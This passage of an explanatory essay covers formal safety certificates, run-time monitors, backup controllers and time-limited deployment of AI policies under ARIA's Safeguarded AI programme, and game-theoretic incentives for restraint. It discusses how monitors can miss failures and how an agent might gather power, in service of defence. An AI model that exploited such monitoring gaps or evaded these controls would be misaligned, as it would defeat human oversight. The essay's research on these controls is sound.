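Žikelić and colleagues use two neural networks, one for the policy and one for V. A program called the learner trains both, and a program called the verifier checks the four conditions. The last condition is the hardest to check because the policy and V are both neural networks, so there is no exact formula for the average value of V after the next step. The verifier lays a grid of points over the state space, calculates an upper bound on this average at each point, and uses the bound to test a stricter condition there:

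average of V after the next step < V(x) − τ × K

Here τ is the spacing of the points, and K limits how much the result could change between them. If the stricter condition holds at all the points, the original condition holds everywhere in between. If it fails at a point, the verifier returns that point to the learner as a counterexample. The learner then adjusts the networks, the verifier uses a finer grid, and the process repeats until it produces a proof or runs out of time. Networks with gentler slopes have a smaller K and need fewer points, so training also rewards gentle slopes.

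The researchers tested the method on three simulated tasks: controlling a simple two-dimensional system, balancing an inverted pendulum, and steering past two obstacles. Each network had two hidden layers of 128 units. The method proved success rates of at least 93.3%, 92.1% and 90.4%, within a three-hour limit. These are lower bounds, so the policies may be safer than the proofs show, but a grid operator still couldn't use a certificate that allows a failure rate of 7% to 10%.

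Another experiment suggests that a policy is hard to certify if it wasn't trained with proof in mind. The researchers gave each policy 20 rounds of initial training, compared with 100 in the main experiment. The method found no proof for any task when it trained only V and kept the policy fixed. When it could also adjust the policy, it proved 96.7% for the two-dimensional system and 80.9% for the obstacles, but failed on the pendulum.

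Some of the fixed policies may really have been unsafe, so the failures aren't necessarily all due to weaknesses in the prover. But the result supports Dalrymple's plan to turn a frontier model into a network that is easy to verify, instead of trying to prove the original model safe.

### Joining small proofs together

A year later, the same group tried dividing a task into parts. In *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023), an agent had to cross a square of nine rooms without hitting the walls, while random noise disturbed every step. A single policy trained for the whole journey sometimes hit a wall, and the method could not prove anything about it.

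The researchers then trained a separate policy and certificate for each short trip between rooms, with a four-hour time limit per trip. Each policy finishes in the region where the next one starts, so the proofs can be combined by multiplying their probabilities. The three policies in their chain had bounds of 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%, which gives an overall bound of about 33%.

In the plotted runs, the agent never entered an unsafe area, which suggests that the chain is much safer than its certificate guarantees. The result is still useful, because the method found a proof for the chain when there was none for the single policy. The choice of parts also matters, since the method could not verify the simplest route, through the bottom-right room.

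Multiplying the bounds for successive periods quickly weakens the overall guarantee. A grid policy with a 99.9% guarantee for each hour has only a 97.6% guarantee for the day. Keeping the daily risk to 3 in 10,000 requires a proof that the risk in each hour is at most about 1.25 in 100,000.

Žikelić and colleagues reduce part of this loss with a stronger theorem. If V falls on average by at least a factor γ at each step, and the system needs at least N steps to reach an unsafe state, then the probability of failure is at most

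γᴺ / λ

where λ is the lowest value of V in an unsafe state. In their example, with γ = 0.99 and λ = 100, this cuts the bound on failure from 1% to 0.13%. The theorem is sound, but the example is too optimistic for the nine rooms. It assumes that V changes by at most 5 per unit of distance. By the measure they use, no two points in the square are more than 6 units apart, so V could rise by at most 30 and could never get from 1 to 100.

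### Neural-network verification in 2025 and 2026

The best public comparison of verification tools is an annual competition in which each tool tries to determine whether stated properties of a set of neural networks hold. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven ranked tools and 25 sets of problems. The tools could run for up to six hours on each set. The largest network, an image classifier, had 138 million parameters (adjustable numbers).

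Networks for control were much smaller. One set covered nine control tasks with two to six state variables, using networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. The designers combined the policy, the certificate and the system's equations into a single network. The tools then had to check, for every state in a bounded space, that the certified region contains only acceptable states and that the system can't leave that region in one step. If a system without random noise can't leave in one step, it can never leave, so this kind of proof needs no deadline either.

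The set closest to the running example concerned electricity. Its networks predict how much power each generator should supply, and have between 22 and 402 inputs and up to 680,000 parameters. The tools had to check whether small changes in demand could make a prediction break the limits on generators, lines or voltages. Each check covers a single moment, while a certificate for a grid policy has to cover thousands of decisions, each of which changes the situation for the next. The designers also acknowledge that the changes in demand they used don't exactly follow physical laws.

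The competition shows that current practice is far from the arrangement davidad wants. When a tool reports that a property fails, it has to supply an input that breaks the property, and the organisers run the network on that input. But a tool can report that a property holds without supplying a proof, so people have to trust the whole tool.

The tools don't always deserve that trust. On the main set of problems, the organisers counted 62 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. A sampling-based tool, whose developer calls its positive answers unsound, gave 55 of them, while the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, gave none.

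The organisers also found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another, because the machines rounded numbers differently. A proof about exact arithmetic may therefore not apply to the network as it runs. Kaulen and colleagues describe mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal. The next competition again compared the tools on scalability and speed (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

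*Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trains controllers and certificates for noisy systems that change continuously in time. It offers one method with strict guarantees and a more scalable one whose guarantees hold only with high probability. The paper reports better scalability, but describes making a neural certificate satisfy its conditions across the whole state space as "an open challenge".

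Other researchers are trying to make better use of cells. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025) aims for tighter abstractions. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (2026) works on factored abstractions, which describe each part of a system separately so that the prover doesn't need a cell for every combination of the parts' states.

### The scaling objection

A commenter on the August 2023 list doubted that model checking could work for davidad's purposes even in principle. Existing tools such as COOL-MC query a neural network for its action in each state and build a model from the results. A world model has far too many states for this. The commenter saw two workarounds, both bad. The prover could stop when its computing budget ran out, leaving some states unchecked, or it could merge states, in which case the result would depend on how well they were merged.

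davidad agreed that there is a trade-off between computing time and the tightness of a bound. But he argued that merging states doesn't have to make a proof unreliable, and pointed the commenter to interval Markov decision processes. Their bounds can be sound after a finite amount of computation, even when the original model has uncountably many states. If a bound is too loose to justify confidence in the policy, the policy stays in the box. In his words, the result is "a flop rather than a foom".

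He is right about soundness. The 0.94% bound in the three-cell example is valid, and it correctly keeps the policy from being deployed. But his reply only shows that loose bounds don't let unsafe policies through. The plan also needs useful policies to pass, because a gatekeeper that rejects everything would leave people with the AI systems they already have.

davidad doesn't expect existing methods to scale well. He wants powerful AI to guide the search for a proof, and the proof to combine several kinds of argument instead of relying on one enormous set of cells. This in turn requires a world model that people can build from separate parts, which he considers the hard part and the one to work on first.

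The disagreement therefore depends on how much structure the world has. A clever AI can find a better V, as in the shortage example, or notice that two regions hardly affect each other. But if every proof has to treat an astronomical number of cases separately, the AI can't write one down, however good its search.

### How far away is a national grid?

With 100 cells for each state variable, a system with two variables has 10,000 cells and a system with six has a trillion. The largest power-flow network has 402 inputs, and a system with that many state variables would have 10⁸⁰⁴ cells, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A detailed model of a national grid would have many thousands of variables, so a faster computer won't make this approach work.

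The specification makes the problem even larger because the prover has to compare each run with the do-nothing baseline. The simplest approach tracks both copies of the grid together, so if one copy needs a million cells, the pair can need a trillion.

The only realistic approach is to divide the grid into parts and prove something about each, as with the nine rooms. Grid engineers already work with regions and limits on the power that flows between them, which is a good start. Suppose they divide the grid into 500 parts and produce a separate proof for each part for every hour of the day. If these 12,000 proofs share a daily risk of 3 in 10,000 equally, each may allow a risk of only 2.5 in 100 million. The best bound on failure in the 2022 experiments was 3.3%, more than a million times too high.

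This comparison is somewhat unfair to current methods. Physical limits make certain failures impossible in some parts of a grid, and a proof that a failure is impossible uses up none of the allowed risk. The experiments also tested a method and did not aim for extreme reliability. But the published proofs for neural controllers in noisy systems cover very small tasks, while a national grid has many variables and frequent disturbances, and its risk of failure must be very low.

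Dalrymple wants applications that offer the same kind of problem at increasing sizes, from almost trivial to larger than anyone can handle today. For the grid, engineers could sensibly start with a policy that charges the batteries in one district and can't operate anything else. Its state might include only the batteries' charge, the local load and the power available from outside. Existing methods could plausibly certify such a policy, and the engineers could then learn how quickly certification gets harder as they add districts.

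The methods described here need a complete list of state variables and a limit on how sharply the system's behaviour can change, and nobody has either for the whole world. Human behaviour adds a further difficulty. If the model allows any probability from 0 to 1 that someone will sabotage the grid tomorrow, the upper bound on the probability of a blackout is 100% whatever the policy does. The specification could exclude sabotage that the AI didn't cause, but the world model would then have to represent which human actions the AI can influence. Better search won't supply that information, so a proof about the top-level policy requires a kind of world model that doesn't yet exist.

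## What if the world departs from the model during deployment?

Each certificate for the grid policy is conditional: if the grid behaves as the world model allows, the policy keeps to its limits. Suppose the model allows demand of up to 5% above the forecast, and one evening demand is 8% above it. The proof no longer rules out a blackout. It no longer covers the budget either, because the cost calculations assumed ordinary demand, and it no longer shows that the policy will shut down on Sunday with the grid in a safe state. All the proofs use the same model, so one wrong assumption can void every limit at once. (The figures for the grid here and below are illustrative.)

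Andrew Dickson made this objection in a 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification. He wrote that proofs would apply only to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. Nora Ammann, who wrote the Guaranteed Safe AI position paper with Dalrymple and others, quotes him in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. One of Dickson's examples is the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Engineers proved that its onboard software would run as designed, but had no proof that the lander would land or that a short circuit wouldn't disable the computer. Dickson adds that a proof about a physical process needs detailed data on the starting conditions as well as correct rules.

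Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar case about biology in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He estimates that the proposals require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because scientists don't yet know what much of the RNA in the human body does.

A power grid is a much easier case. Dalrymple wanted early applications where scientists already understand the main processes, engineers can measure them well, and small errors in the starting conditions don't make the prediction unreliable. Those criteria address much of the objection for a policy that charges batteries, but they don't help with a top-level policy that is meant to end the acute risk period and might have to deal with pandemics.

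### Does the model have to be exact?

Dickson took supporters of the approach to be promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replied that a specification can allow some probability of harm, and that the aim is to bound that probability. The correction is fair but doesn't answer the main objection, because a bound of 3 in 10,000 depends on the model as much as a bound of zero does.

Ammann's main answer is that the model can be vague as long as it is true. She wants a *sound over-approximation*, a model that allows everything the real system can do and possibly more. For example, a model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees can be correct without predicting the exact temperature. The starting conditions can also be given as ranges, so engineers don't need complete data. Credal sets are one way to build such a model.

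Ammann gives the example of a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The hardest part to model was the soft rubber of the bat hitting the ball, but an approximation with three extra springs was good enough for the robot to beat most people. She acknowledges that this approximation has no certified limit on its error, so the example shows that a simple model can be useful, but not that such a model can be proved sound.

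One commenter on Ammann's post called it "risible" to claim that sound over-approximations could be both feasible and informative. That seems too strong for a power line, because physics limits how much current it can carry before it overheats. The objection is more serious for models of people, who have no comparable limits.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI that could threaten humanity would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, which suggests that sufficiently accurate models of the world are possible. But people may not be able to read a model that works for an AI, and an attacker has to predict only the effects of its own plan, while a safety proof has to cover everything that could go wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues further point out that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world that could be false, and that a formal model at least makes them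 explicit. This is a good reason to prefer an explicit model, although it doesn't make the model accurate.

### Six levels of world model

The position paper ranks world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The table adds an example from the grid for each level.

| Level | World model | Grid example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, so the assumptions stay hidden in the training data | A policy trained on old control-room records |
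| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can read | A neural network that predicts the next hour's sensor readings |
| 2 | A trained system that generates causal models, which people test by checking whether it takes established scientific models seriously enough | An AI that proposes many possible explanations of demand |
| 3 | One or more causal models that human experts have fully audited | A readable model of demand, faults and repairs |
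| 4 | A model with a proof that it is a sound simplification of physical law | A limit on the temperature of a power line |
| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world | A program that can never send more than ten instructions a minute |

Dalrymple's thesis aimed for levels 2 to 4. Human audit, which defines level 3, makes people more likely to spot a false assumption, but the auditors can share a blind spot. Even level 4 has gaps. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a perfect model of physics wouldn't show whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells.

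One system can use strong models for its hardware and weaker ones for people, which partly answers the worry that every limit fails together. If a separate timer cuts power to the policy's computer on Sunday night, the shutdown depends on the timer and its wiring, whatever happens to demand. Dalrymple and colleagues list hardware with a provable time limit among the easier early projects. A metered cap on spending can also be independent of the demand model. But the timer can only stop the policy, and any assurance that the grid will then be in a safe state still depends on the larger model.

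### Checking the assumptions during the run

*Run-time monitoring* compares sensor readings with what the model allows. Dalrymple wanted the monitor to focus on the assumptions used in the safety proof. For the grid, these might be that demand stays within 5% of the forecast, that no more than one major line fails at a time, and that battery readings are accurate to 1%. If a reading violates one of these assumptions, the operator knows the certificate no longer applies, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

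The proof shows what follows if its assumptions hold, and the monitor tests whether they do. The commenter who doubted sound over-approximations overlooked this condition in calling monitoring an excellent idea but "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". The commenter is right, though, that the word "guarantee" can mislead. Once an assumption fails, safety depends on how quickly the monitor detects the failure and what happens next, and the policy's certificate covers neither. Ammann's 2026 thesis accordingly describes monitoring as defence in depth, an extra layer of protection in case another fails.

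Switching the policy off may also be dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that nobody should disable the controller of a moving car. They want a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state. They suggest that a self-driving car could have several levels of backup, each with a more limited specification and weaker assumptions about the road.

### The black-box simplex architecture

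A backup helps only if it takes over while it can still prevent an accident. An aircraft heading for a mountain may be too close to turn by the time an alarm sounds. Engineers have long used the *simplex architecture* to switch to a backup in time. An advanced controller, which nobody has proved safe, runs the system until a *decision module* detects that continuing could soon cause an accident. A simpler controller, already proved safe, then takes over.

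Proving the simpler controller safe is often hard. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove that requirement by checking the backup's plans as the system runs. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, which combine software and physical equipment.) At every time step:

1. The advanced controller proposes one command.
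2. The backup controller writes a plan that begins with this command and continues with its own commands for reaching safety.
3. The decision module uses a model of the system to test the plan. It accepts the plan only if the system would stay safe throughout, and would remain safe forever if it then kept repeating the last command. This has to be true for every disturbance the model allows.
4. If the plan passes, the module stores it in place of the old one. If it fails, or the test takes too long, the module keeps the old plan.
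5. The module carries out the first command of the stored plan and removes it from the list. If only one command is left, the module repeats it.

The system therefore follows the advanced controller's command only when there is a tested escape route from wherever that command leads. A car, for example, might pull over and stop. A group of aircraft could fly in circles that don't cross until people resolve the problem.

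The safety proof is by induction. The system starts with a safe stored plan. If the stored plan is safe at one step, the rest of it is safe at the next, because the decision module tested the whole plan against every allowed disturbance. The module replaces a plan only with another safe one. The system therefore has a safe plan at every step, however badly the two controllers behave. People have to trust only the decision module, the first plan and the model.

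A module that rejected every new plan would also be safe, but the advanced controller would never be in control. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, which states that the advanced controller keeps control throughout if it never proposes a command that rules out recovery, the backup always finds a safe plan when one exists, and the module accepts every safe plan.

They tested the design in simulation. Twelve robots crossed a circle, and the module rejected the proposed plan ten times. All twelve reached the opposite side, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, just above the required 1.7. In a harder test, F-16 aircraft flew towards one another with neural networks to prevent collisions. The networks came from a system designed for two aircraft. With three, the networks alone let two aircraft pass within 175 feet of each other. The black-box design kept them at least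 1,602 feet apart, against a requirement of 1,500. With 15 aircraft, the smallest gap was 1,500.5 feet.

The 15-aircraft system has 240 state variables, far too many for a proof that divides the states into cells. The module can handle it because it tests one plan from the current state instead of every plan from every state. The test still takes time. On the researchers' laptop, each aircraft's simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time. A computer simulating all 15 in turn would run less than four times faster than real time, so in the two seconds between decisions it could simulate only about seven seconds ahead. Uncertainty adds computation because the module has to track every state the system could reach. For seven robots with simple dynamics, that took about two milliseconds.

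These experiments provide little evidence about how the method performs when its model is wrong, because the module tested plans with the same aircraft model that the simulation used. Mehmood and colleagues state that their method, like traditional control theory, needs an accurate model.

Ammann suggests using the design for advanced AI. The certificate for the AI would then need to show only that the backup could still recover after the next couple of time steps. She offers this as one answer to Dickson's complaint that proofs will cover periods too short to be useful. It makes the proof about the AI much easier, but someone must still show that the backup can keep the system safe from there. That is harder for a grid than for a car, because a grid has no equivalent of pulling over. Because severe storms keep returning, the test would also have to allow a small probability of failure over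 a limited period.

### When demand leaves the range on day three

Suppose a grid policy starts a seven-day run on Monday. The district's power stations can supply 1,000 megawatts, which is the forecast demand for Wednesday evening. Batteries cover anything above that until a standby power station starts, which takes two hours. The policy's certificate assumes that demand is at most 5% above the forecast, so it requires the batteries to hold 100 megawatt-hours, enough to supply 50 megawatts for two hours.

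The backup controller is slower and more expensive to run, but its proof covers demand up to 12% above the forecast. This follows Dalrymple's idea that the backup should have stronger guarantees in a wider variety of situations. The backup needs 120 megawatts for two hours, or 240 megawatt-hours.

At four o'clock on Wednesday, the batteries hold 300 megawatt-hours and electricity prices are high. The policy proposes selling 180 megawatt-hours at once, leaving 120. Its own certificate allows this, but the decision module rejects the sale because the backup couldn't recover from the worst case in its wider range, so the batteries stay at 300 megawatt-hours.

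At five o'clock, demand jumps to 8% above the forecast. The monitor reports that an assumption has failed, and the backup takes control and starts the standby station. The batteries supply the missing 80 megawatts for two hours, which uses 160 megawatt-hours and leaves 140. If the sale had gone ahead, the batteries would have run out at half past six, half an hour before the standby station was ready.

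At four o'clock every reading was still normal, so the monitor alone would not have prevented the blackout. The recovery test prevented it, but only because it used a wider range than the policy's own proof. If both had assumed 5%, the module would have approved the sale. The wider range requires the policy to keep another 140 megawatt-hours in reserve every day, even when they aren't needed.

In the design by Mehmood and colleagues, the advanced controller regains control as soon as a new plan passes the test. That would be unwise here, even if demand fell back to 3% above the forecast on Thursday, because Wednesday's demand disproved an assumption behind the certificate and nobody yet knows why. The backup should run the grid until engineers have found the cause and verified a policy against a corrected model, even if that takes the rest of the week. If demand had risen 13% above the forecast,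 neither proof would have applied, and the operator would have needed a simpler fallback, such as keeping the hospitals supplied and disconnecting other customers in a fixed order.

### Errors that don't set off an alarm

A single reading can show that demand has left its range, but a wrong probability is much harder to detect. Suppose the model gives a fault a 1 in 10,000 chance each hour, and the true chance is 1 in 1,000. A week has 168 hours, so about 85% of weeks will pass without the fault. Over a year, engineers should expect about nine faults where the model predicts about one. The scheduled review can catch this error if it combines records from many runs, but a monitor that resets each week probably won't.

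A monitor also can't detect an omission from the specification, such as the patients who use breathing machines at home. The review can correct it if doctors or families report the problem.

The policy itself can cause some of the changes that are hardest to detect. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to them, so safety over a million miles may not predict safety over the next million. They advise assuming that powerful AI will create unprecedented situations.

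On the grid, a successful policy could change how people prepare for blackouts. After two years without one, a hospital tests its emergency generator less often, and patients stop replacing the batteries in their breathing machines. Demand still matches the forecast, so the monitor detects no problem. The weekly review compares the model with data that engineers collect, which doesn't cover old batteries. Each certificate may appear valid, but the next blackout will hurt more people than the model predicts.

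Regular updates can also hide a slow change. Suppose cheap, reliable electricity leads people to replace gas heating, and demand grows by 0.3% a week. Engineers refit the forecast every Sunday, so the gap between demand and the forecast never comes close to the 5% limit. After a year, demand has grown by about 17%, and the region depends on electricity far more than it did when people approved the policy. The engineers could detect this by keeping the original forecast and comparing demand with it. To find out whether the policy was responsible, they would also need a similar region where people still ran the grid without it.

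A commenter on Ammann's post asked how anyone could produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. Listing what people might do, as the position paper proposes, works best over a short run, when habits have little time to change. Over a long series of runs, it may be safer to give people less to react to, for instance by letting the policy charge batteries but not set electricity prices.

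## Have such limits been put into practice, and would developers accept them?

ARIA has backed Safeguarded AI with £59 million, and the programme's documents include several of the limits on a deployed policy. But neither the 2024 thesis nor the 2026 one requires a deployment to expire. ARIA has also cancelled the two parts of the programme that would have trained a policy under such limits and deployed it.

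### What the ARIA documents ask for

The table shows which limits appear in the two theses and in the technical objectives of three of the programme's funding calls.

| Document | Bounds over a period | Do-nothing baseline | Run-time monitor | Backup controller | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalrymple, thesis, 2024 | Yes, between two stated times | Yes | Yes | Yes, as one option | No |
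| Dalrymple, theory call, April 2024 | Yes, between two stated times | No | Yes | Yes, as the most promising approach | No |
| Dalrymple, applications call, August 2024 | No | No | Yes, as part of the gatekeeper | No | No |
| Dalrymple, machine-learning call, April 2025 | Yes, for a "finite horizon" | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ammann, thesis, 2026 | Yes, through temporal logic | Yes | Yes | Yes, as an example | No |

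A proof that covers a period doesn't make the policy stop when the period ends. The general rule that nothing runs without a valid certificate implies it should, but Dalrymple and Ammann don't say who would switch the policy off, how soon people would have to verify it again, or what would happen if they were late.

Dalrymple asked for tools that would make renewal easier. In the theory call, he wanted a small change to one component to require only small changes to the proof certificates. He also wanted stakeholders to keep adjusting the specification as their needs changed. His favoured route to a certifiable system was to train a backup controller, as in the black-box simplex architecture.

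The machine-learning call, with its finite-horizon guarantees, came closest to the 2022 idea of a time-bounded policy. ARIA cancelled this part of the programme first. Dalrymple was mainly interested in harm that the AI system itself might cause, which is the harm a do-nothing baseline is meant to isolate.

### Where the money went

In the 2024 thesis, Dalrymple gave each part of the programme a sceptical claim to disprove. For the work on theory and software tools, the claim was that nobody could formally specify safety in the real world. For the machine-learning work, it was that a provably safe AI would cost too much to compete. For the applications work, it was that organisations would not use such a system when they could adopt mainstream AI. ARIA stopped the work on cost and adoption before either question was answered.

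The theory work went ahead, with up to £3.5 million for its first year. ARIA lists 22 projects. One is by Vanessa Kosoy, who helped develop infra-Bayesianism, the theory behind davidad's treatment of human choices. Another, by Mirco Giacobbe, is on supermartingale certificates for statements about what happens over time.

Dalrymple planned a single £18 million award for machine learning, to go to a non-profit. In the June 2025 call, Dalrymple described "a secure production facility" where frontier AI would stay contained while people used it to produce narrower systems with guarantees. For-profit companies couldn't hold the award, but they could set up an affiliated non-profit. Applicants had to cover governance and security in up to 40 pages, compared with 10 for the technical plan. These precautions were taken because a method for making AI obey any specification would also work for a harmful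 one.

ARIA stopped the competition close to its deadline of 1 October 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad recalls telling colleagues that they would probably choose no team. By then he expected ordinary AI progress to supply many of the abilities that the team would have developed. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't just stop the competition, and davidad quickly agreed. The £18 million went to the work on tools.

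The applications work started with £5.4 million for pilot projects. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine teams took part, two of them led from Oxford. Dalrymple planned to follow this with just over £8 million for two to four full-time teams to build products for areas such as energy. In 2026 ARIA dropped that second phase but let the pilots finish, and said it might extend a few of them.

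davidad then moved from programme director to technical advisor. His successor, Nora Ammann, had helped to run the programme since before it began. ARIA presented the handover as a continuation, with no changes to the contracts or goals of the teams building the tools. It has since put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, which will test whether AI can help to prove that widely used software and hardware are secure.

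### What the application teams built

The pilots had modest goals. Dalrymple asked the teams to learn what customers needed, gather data, and write a series of increasingly difficult test problems. They would draft models and specifications by hand, because the AI tools didn't exist yet. His stretch goal was for an operator to be using a Safeguarded AI system in its everyday work by 2028.

The SAILS team, led by two executives of the start-up HASH, works on supply chains for medicines. ARIA reports that the team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built a library of mathematical models of supply-chain processes, and identified the most promising uses. The team is now working with industrial partners to build and test products.

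This is useful groundwork, since a specification has to come from people who know the job. But ARIA reports no measured improvement over existing operations and no certificate for a working controller. Neither its programme page nor Ammann's thesis reports a gatekeeper in use anywhere. The original schedule called for finished products or real pilot deployments by the end of 2027, but ARIA has cancelled the funding round that would have paid for them.

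The cancellations also leave the programme's software tools without their planned maintainer. Under the 2025 schedule, programmers would finish the software in August or September 2027 and hand it to the machine-learning organisation, which will now not exist. Ammann lists how to maintain and govern the software among the questions the programme has yet to answer.

### Why ARIA changed course

ARIA's main reason was the speed of AI progress. davidad told ARIA that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and that measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI capabilities, had also exceeded expectations.

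The faster progress undermined the programme's premise that developers might keep high-risk AI from becoming openly available, which ARIA now considers false. Dalrymple had hoped to show developers a safer way to release powerful AI than letting the public send it any request. Ammann says an international consensus on gatekeepers is now less likely to arrive in time, so the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient.

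ARIA's reasons for changing course concern timing. It doesn't report an experiment in which a time limit or a backup controller failed, so the change is little evidence about whether the limits would work. It is some evidence that developers wouldn't adopt them, because the programme's own leaders no longer expect developers to wait for such limits.

The new focus is verified software, which Dalrymple had deliberately left out. In August 2024, Dalrymple wrote that it suited a simplified gatekeeper very well, but that ARIA would fund physical systems instead because the AI community already considered verified software possible and valuable. Verified software is easier than physical systems because it needs no separate model of the world. Dalrymple's leading idea in late 2025 was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic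 control.

A time limit matters less for a firewall than for a grid policy, because a proof that the firewall blocks certain messages doesn't depend on things like how many households have electric heaters. Engineers have to redo the proof when they change the code, and revisit its assumptions when attackers find a new kind of weakness. ARIA has its cybersecurity teams work in eight-week cycles, with a separate team attacking each verified system. This regular re-testing happens during development and doesn't decide whether the finished software may keep running.

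The cybersecurity work could still help to enforce limits, since one of its aims is to contain AI agents and a verified container could enforce a deadline or a token budget. This is an inference from the projects' aim, and they have not reported such a result. The container couldn't test whether the agent had harmed anyone who would have been safe without the agent.

### Would rivals hold back together?

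Even a working gatekeeper would put a developer at a disadvantage if its rivals didn't use one. In an appendix to the 2024 thesis, Dalrymple uses a simple game to ask when restraint could nevertheless be in a developer's interest. Two rivals each choose between mainstream AI and a safe design, which means using superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. He assumes the following:

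- Mainstream AI causes a disastrous accident with probability 50%, and the safe design with probability 0.6%. An accident is worth 0 to both sides.
- Winning the race with mainstream AI, without an accident, is worth 1. Losing to a rival that does so is worth 0.1.
- A safe developer has a 5% chance of beating a mainstream one. Two developers that make the same choice each have a 50% chance of winning.
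- If the safe design wins, the benefits are shared so widely that the loser gets at least 99% as much as the winner.

The safe design also reduces income for a while. Let α₀ be the fraction of mainstream AI's value that it yields during the first T years, after which the restrictions end and it yields the full value. The fraction it keeps overall is

α = α₀ × (1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ

where γ discounts each future year by 5.33%, the US interest rate at the time. Dalrymple's preferred case has T = 10 years and α₀ = 16.9%, so α is about 66%. Each developer's expected payoff is then as follows.

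| Developer's choice | If the rival chooses the safe design | If the rival chooses mainstream AI |
|---|---|---|
| Safe design | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Mainstream AI | 0.51 | 0.28 |

A developer that races against a safe rival wins 95% of the time, but half of those wins end in an accident, so winning contributes 0.475 to its expected payoff. The 5% chance of losing to the safe design adds about 0.03, for a total of 0.51. Holding back yields 0.66, so neither developer gains by breaking an agreement to hold back.

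But racing is also stable, because if the rival races, holding back is worth only 0.08, compared with 0.28 for racing. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, a game in which both sides prefer to cooperate, but only if each expects the other to. Given the payoffs in the table, a developer should hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least 57% likely to hold back too.

Dalrymple summarises the conditions for cooperation as a period of under 15 years and a yield of over 5% of unconstrained AI's value. His formulas give slightly stricter figures when the two conditions are combined. With a yield of 5%, restraint is stable for up to about 14 years, and a 15-year period needs a yield of about 9%. Even with no yield, restraint is stable for about 13 years. In this model, how long the restrictions last matters much more than how much money the safe design earns in the meantime. A developer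 could tolerate short terms, tight budgets and demanding proof requirements if everybody else faced the same restrictions and they ended soon enough.

The result depends heavily on the 50% risk of an accident. Dalrymple chose this number as the least confident assumption rather than deriving it from evidence. His mathematical argument is that 50% is the best compromise when nobody knows which outcome will occur. With his other numbers unchanged, racing is the better choice, whatever the rival does, if the risk is below about 34%. A developer who puts the risk at 20% would therefore break the agreement. But if developers discount the future by only 1% a year, restraint remains stable down to a risk of about 9%.

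The model has only two players, and ARIA's remark about openly available AI suggests that many more now matter. Suppose one racer is enough to spoil an agreement, and a developer has ten rivals that are each 90% likely to keep it. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten keep it is 35%, well below the 57% needed with a single rival. The comparison is rough because the payoffs would be different with eleven players, but it shows how quickly trust becomes harder as rivals are added.

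Developers would also need to know what their rivals were doing. Dalrymple wanted the software tools to be open so that rivals could check each other's certificates. He suggests they might use *zero-knowledge proofs*, which convince somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In the theory call, he imagines a worldwide network of AI systems that each make sure the others aren't causing a catastrophe. But a certificate shows only that a particular policy meets its specification, so an agreement would also need inspections or some way of tracking computing power to detect any uncertified systems a company runs elsewhere.

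### What would limits cost a developer?

If rivals don't agree, a developer that adopts limits bears the burden alone, including the effort of producing proofs. Ammann acknowledges that this effort has historically scaled poorly with system size, but points to a programme by the US defence research agency DARPA in which verified software withstood sustained attacks on real vehicles, including a helicopter. She expects AI to greatly reduce the effort, and the cybersecurity projects should provide some evidence on whether it does. They will provide less evidence about neural controllers in noisy systems, where proofs have so far covered only very small tasks.

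davidad has suggested a reason for AI companies to use the tools without any agreement. He told ARIA that companies are eager for difficult new tasks on which to train their models. A proof checker gives a training signal that is hard to cheat, because a proof has to cover every case and a model can't pass by satisfying a few tests. That is a plausible commercial reason to adopt proof tools. It gives a company no reason to switch off a profitable policy on a fixed date.

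The market also rewards agents that can do longer jobs. METR measures an AI system's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the system completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put this at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, and found that the horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

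These figures show that agents can do more work in a fixed term than they used to, but not how long the agents run. A system may finish in one hour a job that takes a person 16 hours, and a company that needs a dependable agent will want a success rate above 50%. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line program without help, a job that would take human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. An agent with a one-week term could soon do more work than a team does in a year. An operator who wants to leave an agent no time to gather power could therefore limit its computing steps as well as its hours.

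Shorter terms make customers wait longer. Suppose a job takes an agent 40 hours and people need 4 hours to review each renewal. With 8-hour terms, the job needs four renewals, which add 16 hours. One-hour terms would require 39 renewals and add 156 hours, so reviews would take up about 80% of the total time. A competitor whose agent needed no renewals would finish the same job in 40 hours.

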